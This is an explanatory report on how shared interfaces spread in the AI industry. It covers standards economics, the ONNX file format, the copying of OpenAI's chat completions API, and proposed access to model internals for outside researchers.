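# How shared interfaces spread in the AI industry, and whether one for model internals would follow

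## What an interface standard is and how one spreads without a standards body

An interface standard is a shared rule about how two products connect. For example, a nut from one factory fits a bolt from another because both factories cut the thread to the same size, and neither needs to know anything else about how the other works. In software, an interface specifies the format of one program's requests to another and of the replies. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that a program or online service accepts, together with their formats.

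Three such interfaces became common in the AI industry before any standards body adopted them. ONNX is a file format for trained models. OpenAI's chat completions API lets a program send a conversation to a model and receive a reply. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data. Since 2021, researchers have also proposed an interface through which outsiders could read and alter what happens inside the most advanced models.

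### Kinds of standard

Standards differ in who sets them and why firms follow them. A de facto standard is a convention that most of an industry follows although no standards body or law established it; each firm adopts it because enough others have. A consortium specification comes from a group of organisations, such as the Blu-ray Disc Association, that agree on shared rules, often through a non-profit foundation. A formal standard has gone through the set procedure of a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to Farrell and Simcoe's *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), most accredited bodies require a super-majority vote and a formal response to every good-faith objection. Firms may ignore any of these three kinds, but a government compels them to use a legally required standard, which officials may have written themselves or adopted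 from an existing one.

Committees and markets also differ in timing. Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind point out in *Multi-mode standardisation* that a committee settles on one solution before products reach the market, whereas in a market contest rival solutions are already on sale when buyers begin to converge. A government can step in at either stage.

Many interface standards come from outside accredited standards bodies. Farrell and Simcoe cite a count of 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, of which individual companies produced 20 percent, consortia 44 percent and accredited bodies 36 percent. A company can also have its own design made a formal standard later, as Microsoft did by taking its Office file formats through a fast-track procedure at ISO. Critics of such shortcuts say they give a company's design the standing of a formal standard without the usual scrutiny. In European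 cases that Wiegmann and colleagues review, firms that would otherwise have stayed away joined a committee because its standard might become mandatory, and agreement became harder or even impossible.

### Network effects, switching costs and going first

A de facto standard can hold without enforcement because of the network effect, in which an interface becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone is directly more useful when more households have one. Personal computer buyers benefit from each other indirectly, because a computer with more owners attracts more software.

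In their model, a consumer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to them on its own and *y* is the number of users they expect its network to have. The value of *v* rises with *y*, but each additional user adds less. People buy before they know how large each network will become, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. If they expect several sellers to share the market, that may happen instead.

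When firms' products are compatible, *y* includes the customers of every compatible firm, not just one firm's own. Suppose one firm has 900 customers and its rival has 100. Linking the two networks gives the large firm's customers 100 more people to reach and the small firm's customers 900 more, so the large firm loses the advantage of its larger network. Katz and Shapiro accordingly find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would raise total welfare. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even where it would lower total welfare.

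A joint standard needs every firm to take part, so the largest can block it unless the others can pay it to join. An adapter needs only one builder, and a small firm may build one even if the largest firm objects. Katz and Shapiro add that patent and copyright law help determine whether firms in an industry need each other's consent or can act alone.

Switching costs, like network effects, can tie users to an interface. According to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), network effects arise when users want compatibility with other people, and switching costs arise when they want compatibility among their own purchases. A company that has written its software around one API must rewrite and retest that software to move to another. Together, network effects and switching costs can keep an industry on an old interface after a better one has appeared. Farrell and Klemperer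 repeat a rule of thumb from Andy Grove of Intel that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to win. The improvement doesn't need to be as large when converters make the old and new interfaces compatible.

The same forces make firms reluctant to adopt first. A firm that adopts alone bears the cost immediately but gets little of the network benefit until others follow, which they may never do. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared such firms to penguins that want fish but fear that the first one into the water will meet a predator.

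Their 1985 model, which Farrell and Klemperer summarise, shows when the fear is groundless. Suppose two firms would each gain if both adopted but lose by adopting alone. Once firm 1 has adopted, firm 2 does better by adopting too. Firm 1 can foresee this, so it adopts. In theory the argument extends to any number of firms choosing in turn, but it is far less convincing for twenty firms than for two, because the first must trust all the others to know one another's preferences and reason correctly. A large firm has less to fear, because its adoption alone can make it worthwhile for the rest to follow. AM stereo radio had no such leader. Several comparable systems competed, nobody could start a strong bandwagon, and stations adopted slowly.

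In the 1985 model, each firm also does better the earlier it moves, because later firms follow its choice. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "New Hampshire Theorem", after the state whose early primary gives it extra influence over American presidential nominations. A firm may therefore hesitate to adopt an interface it only somewhat likes, yet rush to establish its own.

### Committees against markets

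Suppose two firms must choose between two designs. Each prefers its own but would rather share the other's than have incompatible products. In an invented example, the firm whose design wins gets 7, the firm that gives way gets 4, and each gets 1 if their products are incompatible. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared three ways to settle such a dispute.

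In the market, the firms do not talk to each other. In each round, a firm either commits irrevocably to its own design or waits. If one commits, the other follows. If both commit in the same round, they are stuck with incompatible products. With the numbers above, and if waiting costs almost nothing and both firms behave alike, each firm has a one-half chance of committing in each round. Committing then brings either 7 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 4, which is no better than following. Each round has a one-half chance of producing a single leader and a one-quarter chance of a clash; otherwise both wait and the contest continues. One contest in three therefore ends in a clash.

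In the committee, neither firm adopts a design until both agree, so they cannot end up with incompatible ones. Each round, a firm either insists on its own design or concedes. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first, and the less they lose by waiting, the longer they hold out. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* observes that members often arrive with vested interests in incompatible positions, and that users wait while the members argue.

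Farrell and Saloner found that the committee coordinates more often than the market but takes longer, and that it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. This may be because, with the invented numbers, a committee member can concede at once and take 4, so it never has to accept less from the talks. In the market, a firm that would settle for 4 has to wait for its rival to lead.

Their third arrangement is a hybrid in which the firms negotiate, but either may break off at any point and commit on its own. In the model, this freedom improves the committee's results, although the firms end up incompatible if both use it at the same moment. Negotiation makes incompatibility less likely than in an open contest, and either firm can end a deadlock by committing. The more the firms care about agreeing, relative to winning, the more closely the hybrid resembles a pure committee. Farrell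 and Simcoe see a similar logic in "rough consensus and running code", the informal motto of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the Internet's core protocols. Engineers there try out designs before every issue is settled, but they want broad agreement before anyone builds on them widely.

The model has only two players, who know each other's preferences. Farrell and Klemperer report that with more players, delays can become very long if a standard needs near-unanimity and nobody gains by conceding until the others concede too. Wiegmann and colleagues cite later work by van Wegberg in which the hybrid performed best only when switching costs were relatively low.

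### What happens inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers, typically thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". These lists are called the model's activations, or hidden states.

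After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers for the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 becomes about −0.69, and one of 0.01 becomes about −4.6. They are convenient because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

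The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the lists. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations are computed anew each time. A gradient measures how much some result, such as the log-probability of the answer "yes", would change if one of the numbers inside the model changed slightly. Software computes gradients by working backwards from the output through the layers. Developers use the gradients for the weights to train a model, and researchers can use the gradients for the activations to find which parts of the computation mattered most to an answer.

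Reading activations means copying the lists at chosen layers and tokens while the model runs. A researcher might collect them for thousands of true and false statements, then train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Steering means changing a list before the next layer receives it. In the simplest form, the researcher replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a list of the same length and *α* scales it. One common way to get *v* is to average the activations over one set of prompts, say polite ones, and subtract the average over a contrasting set. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model behaves as before once the researcher stops adding *αv*.

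The amount of data is a practical problem. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each layer produces about 655,000 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, a thousand-token prompt produces about 1.3 gigabytes. A usable interface therefore has to let researchers choose the layers and tokens they want, or run their analysis where the model runs and download only the result.

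### Access without the weights

Whoever holds the weights can do all of this, and can also copy the model, retrain it, and run it without the developer's safeguards. An outsider who only sends requests to a running model can do much of the same analysis while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the usual terms. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model. The paper places "de facto white-box" access between grey and white. It lets a user run any process on the system indirectly, but not copy its parameters. An interface to model internals could provide something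 close to de facto white-box access.

"Grey-box access" is used in different senses, so one reader could take a promise of it to mean activations while another takes it to mean server logs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and tool records of a deployed model but none of its internals. Access and possession are not perfectly distinct either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. That gives developers a reason for caution even when they don't hand over the weights.

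ONNX, chat completions and the Model Context Protocol all spread by adoption, but an interface to model internals may not, for economic reasons. A company can imitate the format of a rival's public API in its own product, much as Katz and Shapiro's small firm builds an adapter, but nobody outside a developer can build an adapter to activations that never leave its servers. Outsiders can therefore build whatever interface they like for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, while an interface to a closed model requires the developer's consent or a law that compels it. The network effect is probably weaker too, because those who would gain most directly are researchers and evaluators, a small group compared with the paying customers who make a commercial API worth copying. It is still unclear whether market adoption could bring such an interface to closed models or whether that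 would take an agreement among companies or a law, and which developer would have to go first.

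## 2017 to 2026: ONNX, a shared file format for trained models

ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is a file format that lets a developer train a model with one company's software and run it with another's. Facebook and Microsoft introduced it in September 2017. Several chip makers and Amazon's cloud division joined them within three months, and a non-profit foundation has hosted ONNX since 2019.

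### The problem in 2017

Developers build neural networks with a framework, a software library that supplies ready-made layers, computes gradients and runs the training. In 2017 they could choose among Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and Caffe2, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit, the Amazon-backed MXNet and several others. Each framework saved models in its own format, which the others could not easily read.

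Facebook had this problem internally. Its researchers liked PyTorch because it was flexible, while its products ran on Caffe2, which its engineers had tuned for speed and for phones. In *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, Quiñonero Candela (2017) wrote that organisations in this position often made researchers work in the production system or translated models by hand.

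The variety of chips added to the work. Connecting five frameworks directly to six kinds of chip requires 30 converters. If every framework can write one common format and every chip's software can read it, 11 are enough. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) write in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* that a common format scales better, but a converter built for one pair can be more closely tailored to that pair.

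### What an ONNX file contains

The ONNX specification has three parts: a way of describing a computation as a graph, a set of data types and a list of built-in operators. An operator is a single mathematical step, such as multiplying two matrices. Each node in the graph applies one operator and has named inputs and outputs. A node's output passes to any later node that has an input with the same name. The values are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and the data types range from 4-bit to 64-bit numbers. The file also contains the model's weights.

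Suppose a PyTorch user exports a tiny network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two units and one output. It has nine weights: a matrix *W1* with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), offsets *b1* of (0, −1), a matrix *W2* of (0.5, 2) and an offset *b2* of 1. The exported graph has three nodes, which are a Gemm, a Relu and another Gemm. Gemm multiplies its input by a matrix and adds the offsets, and Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input *x* = (1, 2), the computation is as follows.

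| Operator | Inputs | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemm | *x*, *W1*, *b1* | *a* | (−1, 3) |
| Relu | *a* | *h* | (0, 3) |
| Gemm | *h*, *W2*, *b2* | *y* | 7 |

The file contains no Python, and the software that runs it doesn't need PyTorch. A phone app can read the nine weights and three nodes, carry out the steps and also get 7. The specification doesn't prescribe how to carry out the steps, so a chip maker's compiler may merge the Relu step into the multiplication before it, or turn the whole graph into instructions for the chip maker's own hardware.

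The hidden layer's activations are the values of *h*. Anyone who has the file can add *h* to the graph's list of outputs, and the software will return (0, 3) along with the answer. In this sense ONNX makes a model's internals easy to read, but only for people who have the weights.

Exporting from PyTorch was harder than from Caffe2, because a PyTorch model is an ordinary program, while Caffe2 already used graphs. Facebook's engineers wrote a tracer, which runs the program once and records the operations. Quiñonero Candela gives the example of a program that adds *x* and *y* if a complicated test is true and multiplies them otherwise. If the test is true during tracing, the file contains only the addition. This is harmless when the test always has the same result, for instance because it depends only on the size of the input. When the result varies with the data, a single trace cannot represent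 the program, and the 2017 tracer did not handle such models. ONNX now has operators for conditions and loops.

The list of operators has to grow as researchers invent new kinds of layer, so ONNX's maintainers publish operators in numbered sets. Each file lists the number of the set it relies on, and software must support every operator in that set or reject the file. When the maintainers revise an operator, they publish the new version under a new set number, so older files keep their meaning. Jajal and colleagues counted 18 operator sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. A company can also define its own operators, but a file that uses them will run only on software that supports them.

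### From two companies to a foundation

Facebook and Microsoft announced ONNX on 7 September 2017, with support in PyTorch, Caffe2 and the Cognitive Toolkit to follow that month. On 10 October, Jia (2017), in *ONNX AI Format Adds Partners*, named six more supporters: AMD, ARM, Huawei, IBM, Intel and Qualcomm. All six design chips, and a common format could save them work. Microsoft expected the same benefit for Project Brainwave, its own hardware for running models, because its engineers could work on speed instead of writing "duplicative code for converting models".

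Amazon's cloud division followed on 16 November, when AWS's *Announcing ONNX support for Apache MXNet* (2017) introduced a package that imports ONNX files into MXNet. In December, Facebook's *ONNX v1 released* (2017) declared the first version ready for production and listed NVIDIA as a new supporter. That version suited most image models, but support for more dynamic models, such as those for language, was still to come.

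A company can announce support for a file format with little effort, but the format is useful only if good software can run the files. Microsoft released the source code of its software for this, ONNX Runtime, on 4 December 2018 (Microsoft, *ONNX Runtime is now open source*, 2018). Hardware makers can add modules called execution providers, which run the model's operations on their own chips. At the time of the release, Intel and NVIDIA were already helping to build such modules for their products.

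Microsoft had developed ONNX Runtime for its own use. Its teams trained models in many frameworks and ran them on many kinds of device, and Microsoft wrote in *ONNX joins Linux Foundation* (2019) that each additional target multiplied the effort. According to Microsoft, the models it converted ran twice as fast on average as before, and a grammar checker in Office responded 14.6 times faster. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, against its own earlier software, but they explain why it kept paying for the work.

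On 14 November 2019, ONNX moved to the LF AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. The LF AI Foundation (2019) called the move a milestone in making the format vendor-neutral. It listed 30 companies that had built ONNX into products, including Apple, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and counted 138 contributors. ONNX was now a consortium specification, but not a formal standard.

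A steering committee of five people, elected each year, sets the project's direction. Under it, special interest groups maintain parts of the project, such as the operators and the converters, and temporary working groups deal with questions that involve several parts. According to ONNX's *Workshop 2020* (2020), only contributors vote in the elections, and all contributors from one company share a single vote. A large company therefore can't win seats by assigning more engineers to the project.

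ONNX's *Steering Committee* lists the committee's members from 2019 onwards. Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA held the first five seats. Facebook left in 2020 and Amazon in 2022, while IBM, AMD and the laser manufacturer TRUMPF later gained seats. The format has thus continued without one of its founders, Facebook, in its leadership, but Microsoft has had a member in every term on the list, which runs to May 2025.

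### Why Google's competitors started it

TensorFlow was the most widely used framework in 2017, so a chip maker with time to support only one had good reason to choose it. This threatened the smaller frameworks, because developers avoid a framework that runs poorly on the hardware they want. With ONNX, a chip maker could serve PyTorch, Caffe2, the Cognitive Toolkit and MXNet by supporting a single format. Google, which developed TensorFlow, wasn't on the foundation's 2019 list of companies using ONNX.

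This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, but it is an inference from the companies' market positions. In their announcements, Facebook and Microsoft gave developer convenience as their reason and did not mention competition with Google.

Both founders could also benefit from ONNX even if no one else joined. Facebook could move its researchers' models from PyTorch to Caffe2, and Microsoft could run models from many teams on one engine, which made going first much less risky. The case for an interface to model internals is weaker in this respect, because a developer can already study its own model without giving outsiders a shared way to access it.

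ONNX could reach TensorFlow users without Google's cooperation because TensorFlow's code was public. Volunteers had contributed a converter by December 2017, and a year later Microsoft was recommending one called TF2ONNX. Jajal and colleagues note that ONNX's engineers maintain this converter, whereas PyTorch's engineers maintain the one for PyTorch. TF2ONNX is therefore an adapter of the kind Katz and Shapiro describe.

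### NNEF, the rival from an industry consortium

The Khronos Group, the consortium behind the graphics standards OpenGL and Vulkan, had started on the same problem earlier, announcing its Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) in 2016. *Khronos Group Launches the Neural Network Exchange Format* (Oh, 2017) reported the release of a provisional version on 20 December 2017, shortly after the first production version of ONNX. The final version of NNEF followed in August 2018.

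In Khronos Group's *Khronos Releases NNEF 1.0 Standard For Optimized Deployment of Trained Neural Networks* (2018), the companies that praised NNEF were AMD, the chip designer Imagination and AImotive, which also designed hardware for neural networks. ARM, Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm also took part in the working group, so several chip makers backed both NNEF and ONNX. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon did not take part.

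Khronos aimed NNEF at devices such as phones, cars and cameras, and promised a stable specification, while ONNX's operators were changing often. Stability matters to hardware companies because they may sell and support a chip for years after designing it. But developers had to convert a model to NNEF before a chip could read it in that format. At launch, NNEF had converters for TensorFlow and an older framework called Caffe, and support for PyTorch and MXNet was still planned.

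Few developers seem to have adopted NNEF. Of the 92 engineers whom Jajal and colleagues surveyed, 39 used ONNX and only 15 used any other tool for moving models, a category that includes NNEF. Khronos Group's *Khronos NNEF Registry* lists version 1.0.5, from February 2022, as current and version 2.0 as in development. Khronos also offers converters between NNEF and ONNX, so a company that chose NNEF can still use ONNX files.

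NNEF progressed more slowly than ONNX, probably more because of its backers than because a committee developed it. Facebook and Microsoft could add ONNX export to frameworks that developers already used, while the chip makers behind NNEF had no framework of that importance. NNEF's slower progress also fits the theory that committees take longer than markets, but its provisional version came out only about three months after the ONNX announcement, a small gap for a format that would be in use for years.

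### How well the conversion works

A common format's usefulness depends on the converters that translate models into it. Jajal and colleagues examined ONNX's converters through a survey, a study of bug reports and a large conversion test.

Survey invitations went to about 2,200 users of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The 92 who replied, about 4 percent, may have had stronger opinions than those who did not. Forty-one percent of respondents used no tool for moving models between programs, and many developers ran their models directly from the framework they had built them in. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 said they commonly had problems. The most common were crashes during conversion and converted models that performed differently from the originals.

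The researchers then read 200 resolved bug reports, half about the PyTorch converter and half about TF2ONNX. The converter had crashed in 56 percent of them and had produced a valid file that computed the wrong thing in another 33 percent. The second kind of failure is arguably worse, since nothing warns the user. About three-quarters of the faults arose while the converter was replacing the framework's operations with ONNX operators.

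The team tested how often conversion fails, which bug reports can't show because nobody reports successful conversions. They converted 1,761 real models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and 3,544 synthetic ones that a program had generated to test unusual combinations of operators. They then loaded each converted model into ONNX Runtime and compared its outputs with the original's.

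| Result | Real, TensorFlow | Real, PyTorch | Synthetic, TensorFlow | Synthetic, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in Hugging Face's own software, before the converter | 456 | 342 | – | – |
| Converter failed | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Ran, but outputs differed | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Ran with matching outputs | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |
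| Total | 1,761 | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,724 |

Of the real models that reached a converter, 93 percent of the TensorFlow versions and 96 percent of the PyTorch versions ran with matching outputs. Fewer than 1 percent of all the real models that ran gave different outputs, compared with about 26 percent of the synthetic models that ran.

Some of those differences may be harmless. The test counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more, and the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks carry only about seven significant digits, so ordinary rounding can produce an error of that size. The tool that generated the synthetic models uses a tolerance ten thousand times looser. Engineers have no agreed limit for acceptable error, so two of them can disagree about whether the same conversion worked.

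The team also looked for underlying causes. Changes to the operator list correlated only weakly (0.34) with the number of bug reports. Particular operators were not the cause either, since the faulty and correct synthetic models used almost the same ones. Combinations of operators seemed a more likely cause. Of the 320 synthetic models with differing outputs, 312 contained a sequence of operators that appeared in other faulty models but in none of the correct ones. The models that developers use to test the converters contained hardly any of these sequences.

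In the bug reports, TF2ONNX had 18 errors in its algorithms, compared with 6 for the PyTorch converter, and in the test it handled far fewer synthetic models. Jajal and colleagues suggest that ownership may explain the gap in algorithmic errors, because the ONNX team may understand TensorFlow less well than PyTorch's engineers understand PyTorch. If so, an adapter built without the owner's help works, but less reliably than one the owner builds.

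### ONNX in 2025 and 2026, and the formats language models use

ONNX is still in active development. ONNX's *API Reference* describes version 1.23.0, with operator set 28, and a further update came out on 6 October 2026. The project added a way to describe training in 2020, but according to its ONNX page, it still focuses on running trained models. Microsoft still maintains ONNX Runtime and has tied it closely to Windows. Microsoft's *ONNX Runtime v1.23.0* added a feature that lets recent versions of Windows 11 download the right execution provider for the computer's hardware.

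ONNX was late to add support for language models. Attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, has been central to these models since 2017, but for years an ONNX file had to represent it as a series of smaller steps. In May 2025, ONNX added a dedicated Attention operator and two other operators that many language models use (ONNX, 2025). In August, it adapted the Attention operator to reuse stored results from earlier tokens, so that a model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token (ONNX, 2025).

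By then, most downloadable large language models were circulating in two other formats. Hugging Face introduced one of them, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file opens with a short header that gives each tensor's name, data type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the tensors' values. Developers had often shared weights in Python's pickle format, which can run malicious code when opened. Safetensors removes that danger because it holds only data.

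The GGUF file format came out in 2023 as part of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file holds a model's weights, its settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. It usually stores the weights at reduced precision to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 4.5 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight.

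Neither format normally includes a graph of the computation. The program that loads the weights must contain code for that type of model, and programmers must add code for each new type. That would have been a serious drawback in 2017, when designs varied widely. Most language models now have similar designs, and a few programs, such as llama.cpp and the inference server vLLM, run many of them. With fewer combinations to support, a portable graph saves less work, and programmers can tune each design by hand for speed.

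The lack of a graph also affects anyone who wants to study a model's internals. In an ONNX file, every intermediate value has a name, like *h* in the small network above. In safetensors and GGUF files, only the weights have names, so how a researcher finds and reads an activation depends on the program that runs the model.

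## 2020 to 2026: other companies copy OpenAI's chat completions API

OpenAI introduced chat completions, its format for sending a conversation to a model, in March 2023 for its own customers. By February 2024 several open-source programs accepted requests in this format, and rivals including Google and Anthropic later did the same. OpenAI designed chat completions alone and invited nobody to adopt it, unlike ONNX, which began with two founding companies and a round of partner announcements.

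### A request and a response

A program sends its request as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The sample request in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* has only two fields. The table shows both fields and the main parts of the reply.

| | Field | Value in the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | `model` | gpt-6.2-astra | Names the model that should answer |
| Request | `messages` | One message with the role `user`: "Say hello in one sentence." | Contains the conversation so far |
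| Response | `choices` | One message with the role `assistant`: "Hello! How can I assist you today?" | Contains the answer, or several if the program asked for several |
| Response | `finish_reason` | stop | Gives the reason the model stopped writing |
| Response | `usage` | 19 tokens in, 10 out | Shows how much text the customer pays for |

Each message has a role, which identifies its source to the model. Users' messages have the role `user`, and the model's earlier answers have the role `assistant`. Developers put their own instructions, such as "answer only questions about trains", in a `system` message.

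The server doesn't need to store the conversation, because the program sends all of it again with each request. If every message is 100 tokens long, the first request contains 100 tokens, the second 300 (a question, its answer and a new question) and the tenth 1,900. Over ten turns the program sends 10,000 tokens, although the user wrote only 1,000. This is wasteful, but it made the API easier to copy, because other companies didn't have to build storage for conversations.

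Most other fields are optional. `temperature`, a number from 0 to 2, controls how random the answer is. A token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. If `stream` is true, the server sends the answer in pieces as the model writes it. Setting `logprobs` to true requests the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which developers have sometimes restricted.

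Tool calls let a model use functions in the developer's program. Suppose a travel app lists a function called `get_weather`, with a description and one parameter, `city`. When a user asks about Oslo, the model can reply with a tool call that contains the function's name and the argument "Oslo". The app runs the function, adds the result to the conversation as a message with the role `tool`, and sends the conversation back so the model can answer. OpenAI warns that the model may produce invalid JSON or make up parameters, so the app should check the arguments before running the function.

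### How the format spread

OpenAI opened its first API for language models as a private beta on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface. A program sent a prompt, and a model from the GPT-3 family continued it. OpenAI said it sold access instead of releasing the weights partly because it could then cut off customers who misused the models.

The chat endpoint followed on 1 March 2023 (Kahn, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers*, 2023). It gave developers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models. Snap, Quizlet, Instacart and Shopify were among the first customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the new models took a sequence of messages instead of the unstructured text that earlier models took. The model still receives one long run of tokens, because OpenAI's software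 joins the messages and marks where each begins.

Developers soon had many programs that worked only with OpenAI's API. On 9 June 2023 the research group LMSYS, which had made an open-weight model called Vicuna, announced that its FastChat software could answer requests written for that API. *Building a Truly "Open" OpenAI API Server with Open Models Locally* (2023) shows Vicuna running with LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, without changes to LangChain's code. The user gave Vicuna the name of an OpenAI model when starting the server, and LangChain then sent its requests to that server. LMSYS acknowledged that open models still lagged behind OpenAI's on complex tasks.

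vLLM, an inference server from the University of California, Berkeley, came out the same month with an OpenAI-compatible server built in. The example request in the launch post by Kwon, Li and colleagues, *vLLM*, used the older text-completion format, so vLLM's developers were copying OpenAI's API as a whole and not just its chat endpoint.

Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, added support for the chat completions API on 8 February 2024. Ollama's *OpenAI compatibility* (2024) shows that a developer already using OpenAI's Python library had to change only three settings. The base address, to which the library sends every request, becomes an address on the user's computer. The key can be any word, because the library requires one but Ollama ignores it. The model name becomes that of a model on the computer, such as Llama 2. Moving to a commercial host works the same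 way, except that the host checks the key and charges for use.

By May 2024, llama.cpp's documentation listed an OpenAI-compatible chat route among its server's features. The developers made "no strong claims of compatibility" with OpenAI's specification, but they had found that their version was good enough for many apps. There was no official compatibility test, so the only practical measure was whether existing programs worked.

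Companies that sell their own models also adopted OpenAI's format. Cohere released a "Compatibility API" so that customers could move applications built for OpenAI to its models "without major refactoring". Google offers a compatible endpoint for its Gemini models, and Anthropic added one for Claude in early 2025, mainly so that developers could test and compare its models. *LLM-Rosetta* (Ding, 2026) reports that most newer providers, such as Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, use an existing company's format, most commonly chat completions.

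OpenAI eventually made use of these copies itself. In March 2025 it released the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building programs in which models carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), the toolkit also works with models from other companies that provide a "Chat Completions style API endpoint".

### Why copying needed no permission

OpenAI had to publish its format for customers, and anyone else could read the same documentation. To copy the format, a company writes a server that accepts the same fields and returns replies in the same structure. The company doesn't need OpenAI's code or models. It also doesn't have to write a library for its users, because OpenAI's library is open source and lets them change the address it sends requests to.

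The companies copying OpenAI's format also didn't need to wait for each other, so a standards committee would have had little to coordinate. In Farrell and Saloner's models, a firm that adopts a standard alone gains little until others follow. But OpenAI's customers had already built a network of applications around its API, so FastChat could run LangChain applications from its first day, whether or not anyone else copied the format.

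With a compatible API, people who ran open-weight models could use existing applications while keeping their data on their own machines and paying no per-token charge. Rivals could reach OpenAI's customers by making it easier for them to switch. Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Vertex AI* presents the compatible endpoint as an easy way to switch between OpenAI's models and Google's, but advises developers who don't already use OpenAI's libraries to use Google's own.

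Copyright law could have been an obstacle to copying the API. When Google built its Android phone software, it copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later bought. These lines named Java's functions and specified what each one takes in and returns. Google copied them so that programmers could keep using commands they knew, but wrote its own code to carry out the commands. Oracle sued, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the US Supreme Court held six to two that the copying was fair use. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the lines, without deciding whether it did.

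A company that copies chat completions takes much less than Google took from Java, mainly field names and their arrangement, and does so for a similar reason, that developers already know the format. Other parts of the ruling help it less. The Court emphasised that Google had taken Java's commands into a new setting, smartphones, and that Android was not a substitute for Oracle's product. A rival that sells access to language models to OpenAI's customers would find both points harder to argue. Fair use also depends on the facts of each case, so although the ruling makes a lawsuit by OpenAI look unpromising, it does not rule one out. Copiers have a stronger legal position in the European Union, where the Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright in a program protects neither its functionality nor its data file formats.

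OpenAI does not appear to have sued anyone for copying the format. It has also designed a toolkit to work with the copies, which would make it hard for the company to object now.

### Where compatibility fails

Two servers can both accept chat completions requests and still handle them differently. The most awkward failures are those that produce no error message. Google's endpoint, for example, ignores any field it doesn't support. OpenAI's format has a `logit_bias` field that lets developers ban particular tokens from the answer, but Google Cloud's list of supported fields doesn't include it. A program that relies on the ban could therefore receive the banned tokens without any warning.

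Even when another company supports a field, it can have a different effect than it does at OpenAI. For example, `reasoning_effort` controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Google Cloud converts "low" into 1,024 tokens, "medium" into 8,192 and "high" into 24,576. OpenAI does not define its levels as fixed numbers of tokens, so a developer who compares the two companies' models at "medium" may be comparing different amounts of work.

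Open-source servers also vary in what they support. Ollama's first version lacked tool calls and log-probabilities. In May 2026 Heiervang Technologies' *Compatibility matrix* found that all five open-source servers it covered handled ordinary chat requests, with and without streaming. Three of them (Ollama, LM Studio and TabbyAPI) deviated on log-probabilities, repeatable output and answers that must follow a set structure. The matrix is a small project's best effort, and at least one entry is doubtful. It marks llama.cpp as lacking a newer OpenAI interface that llama.cpp's own documentation lists as supported. The general pattern is still plausible, since the most common requests get the most testing.

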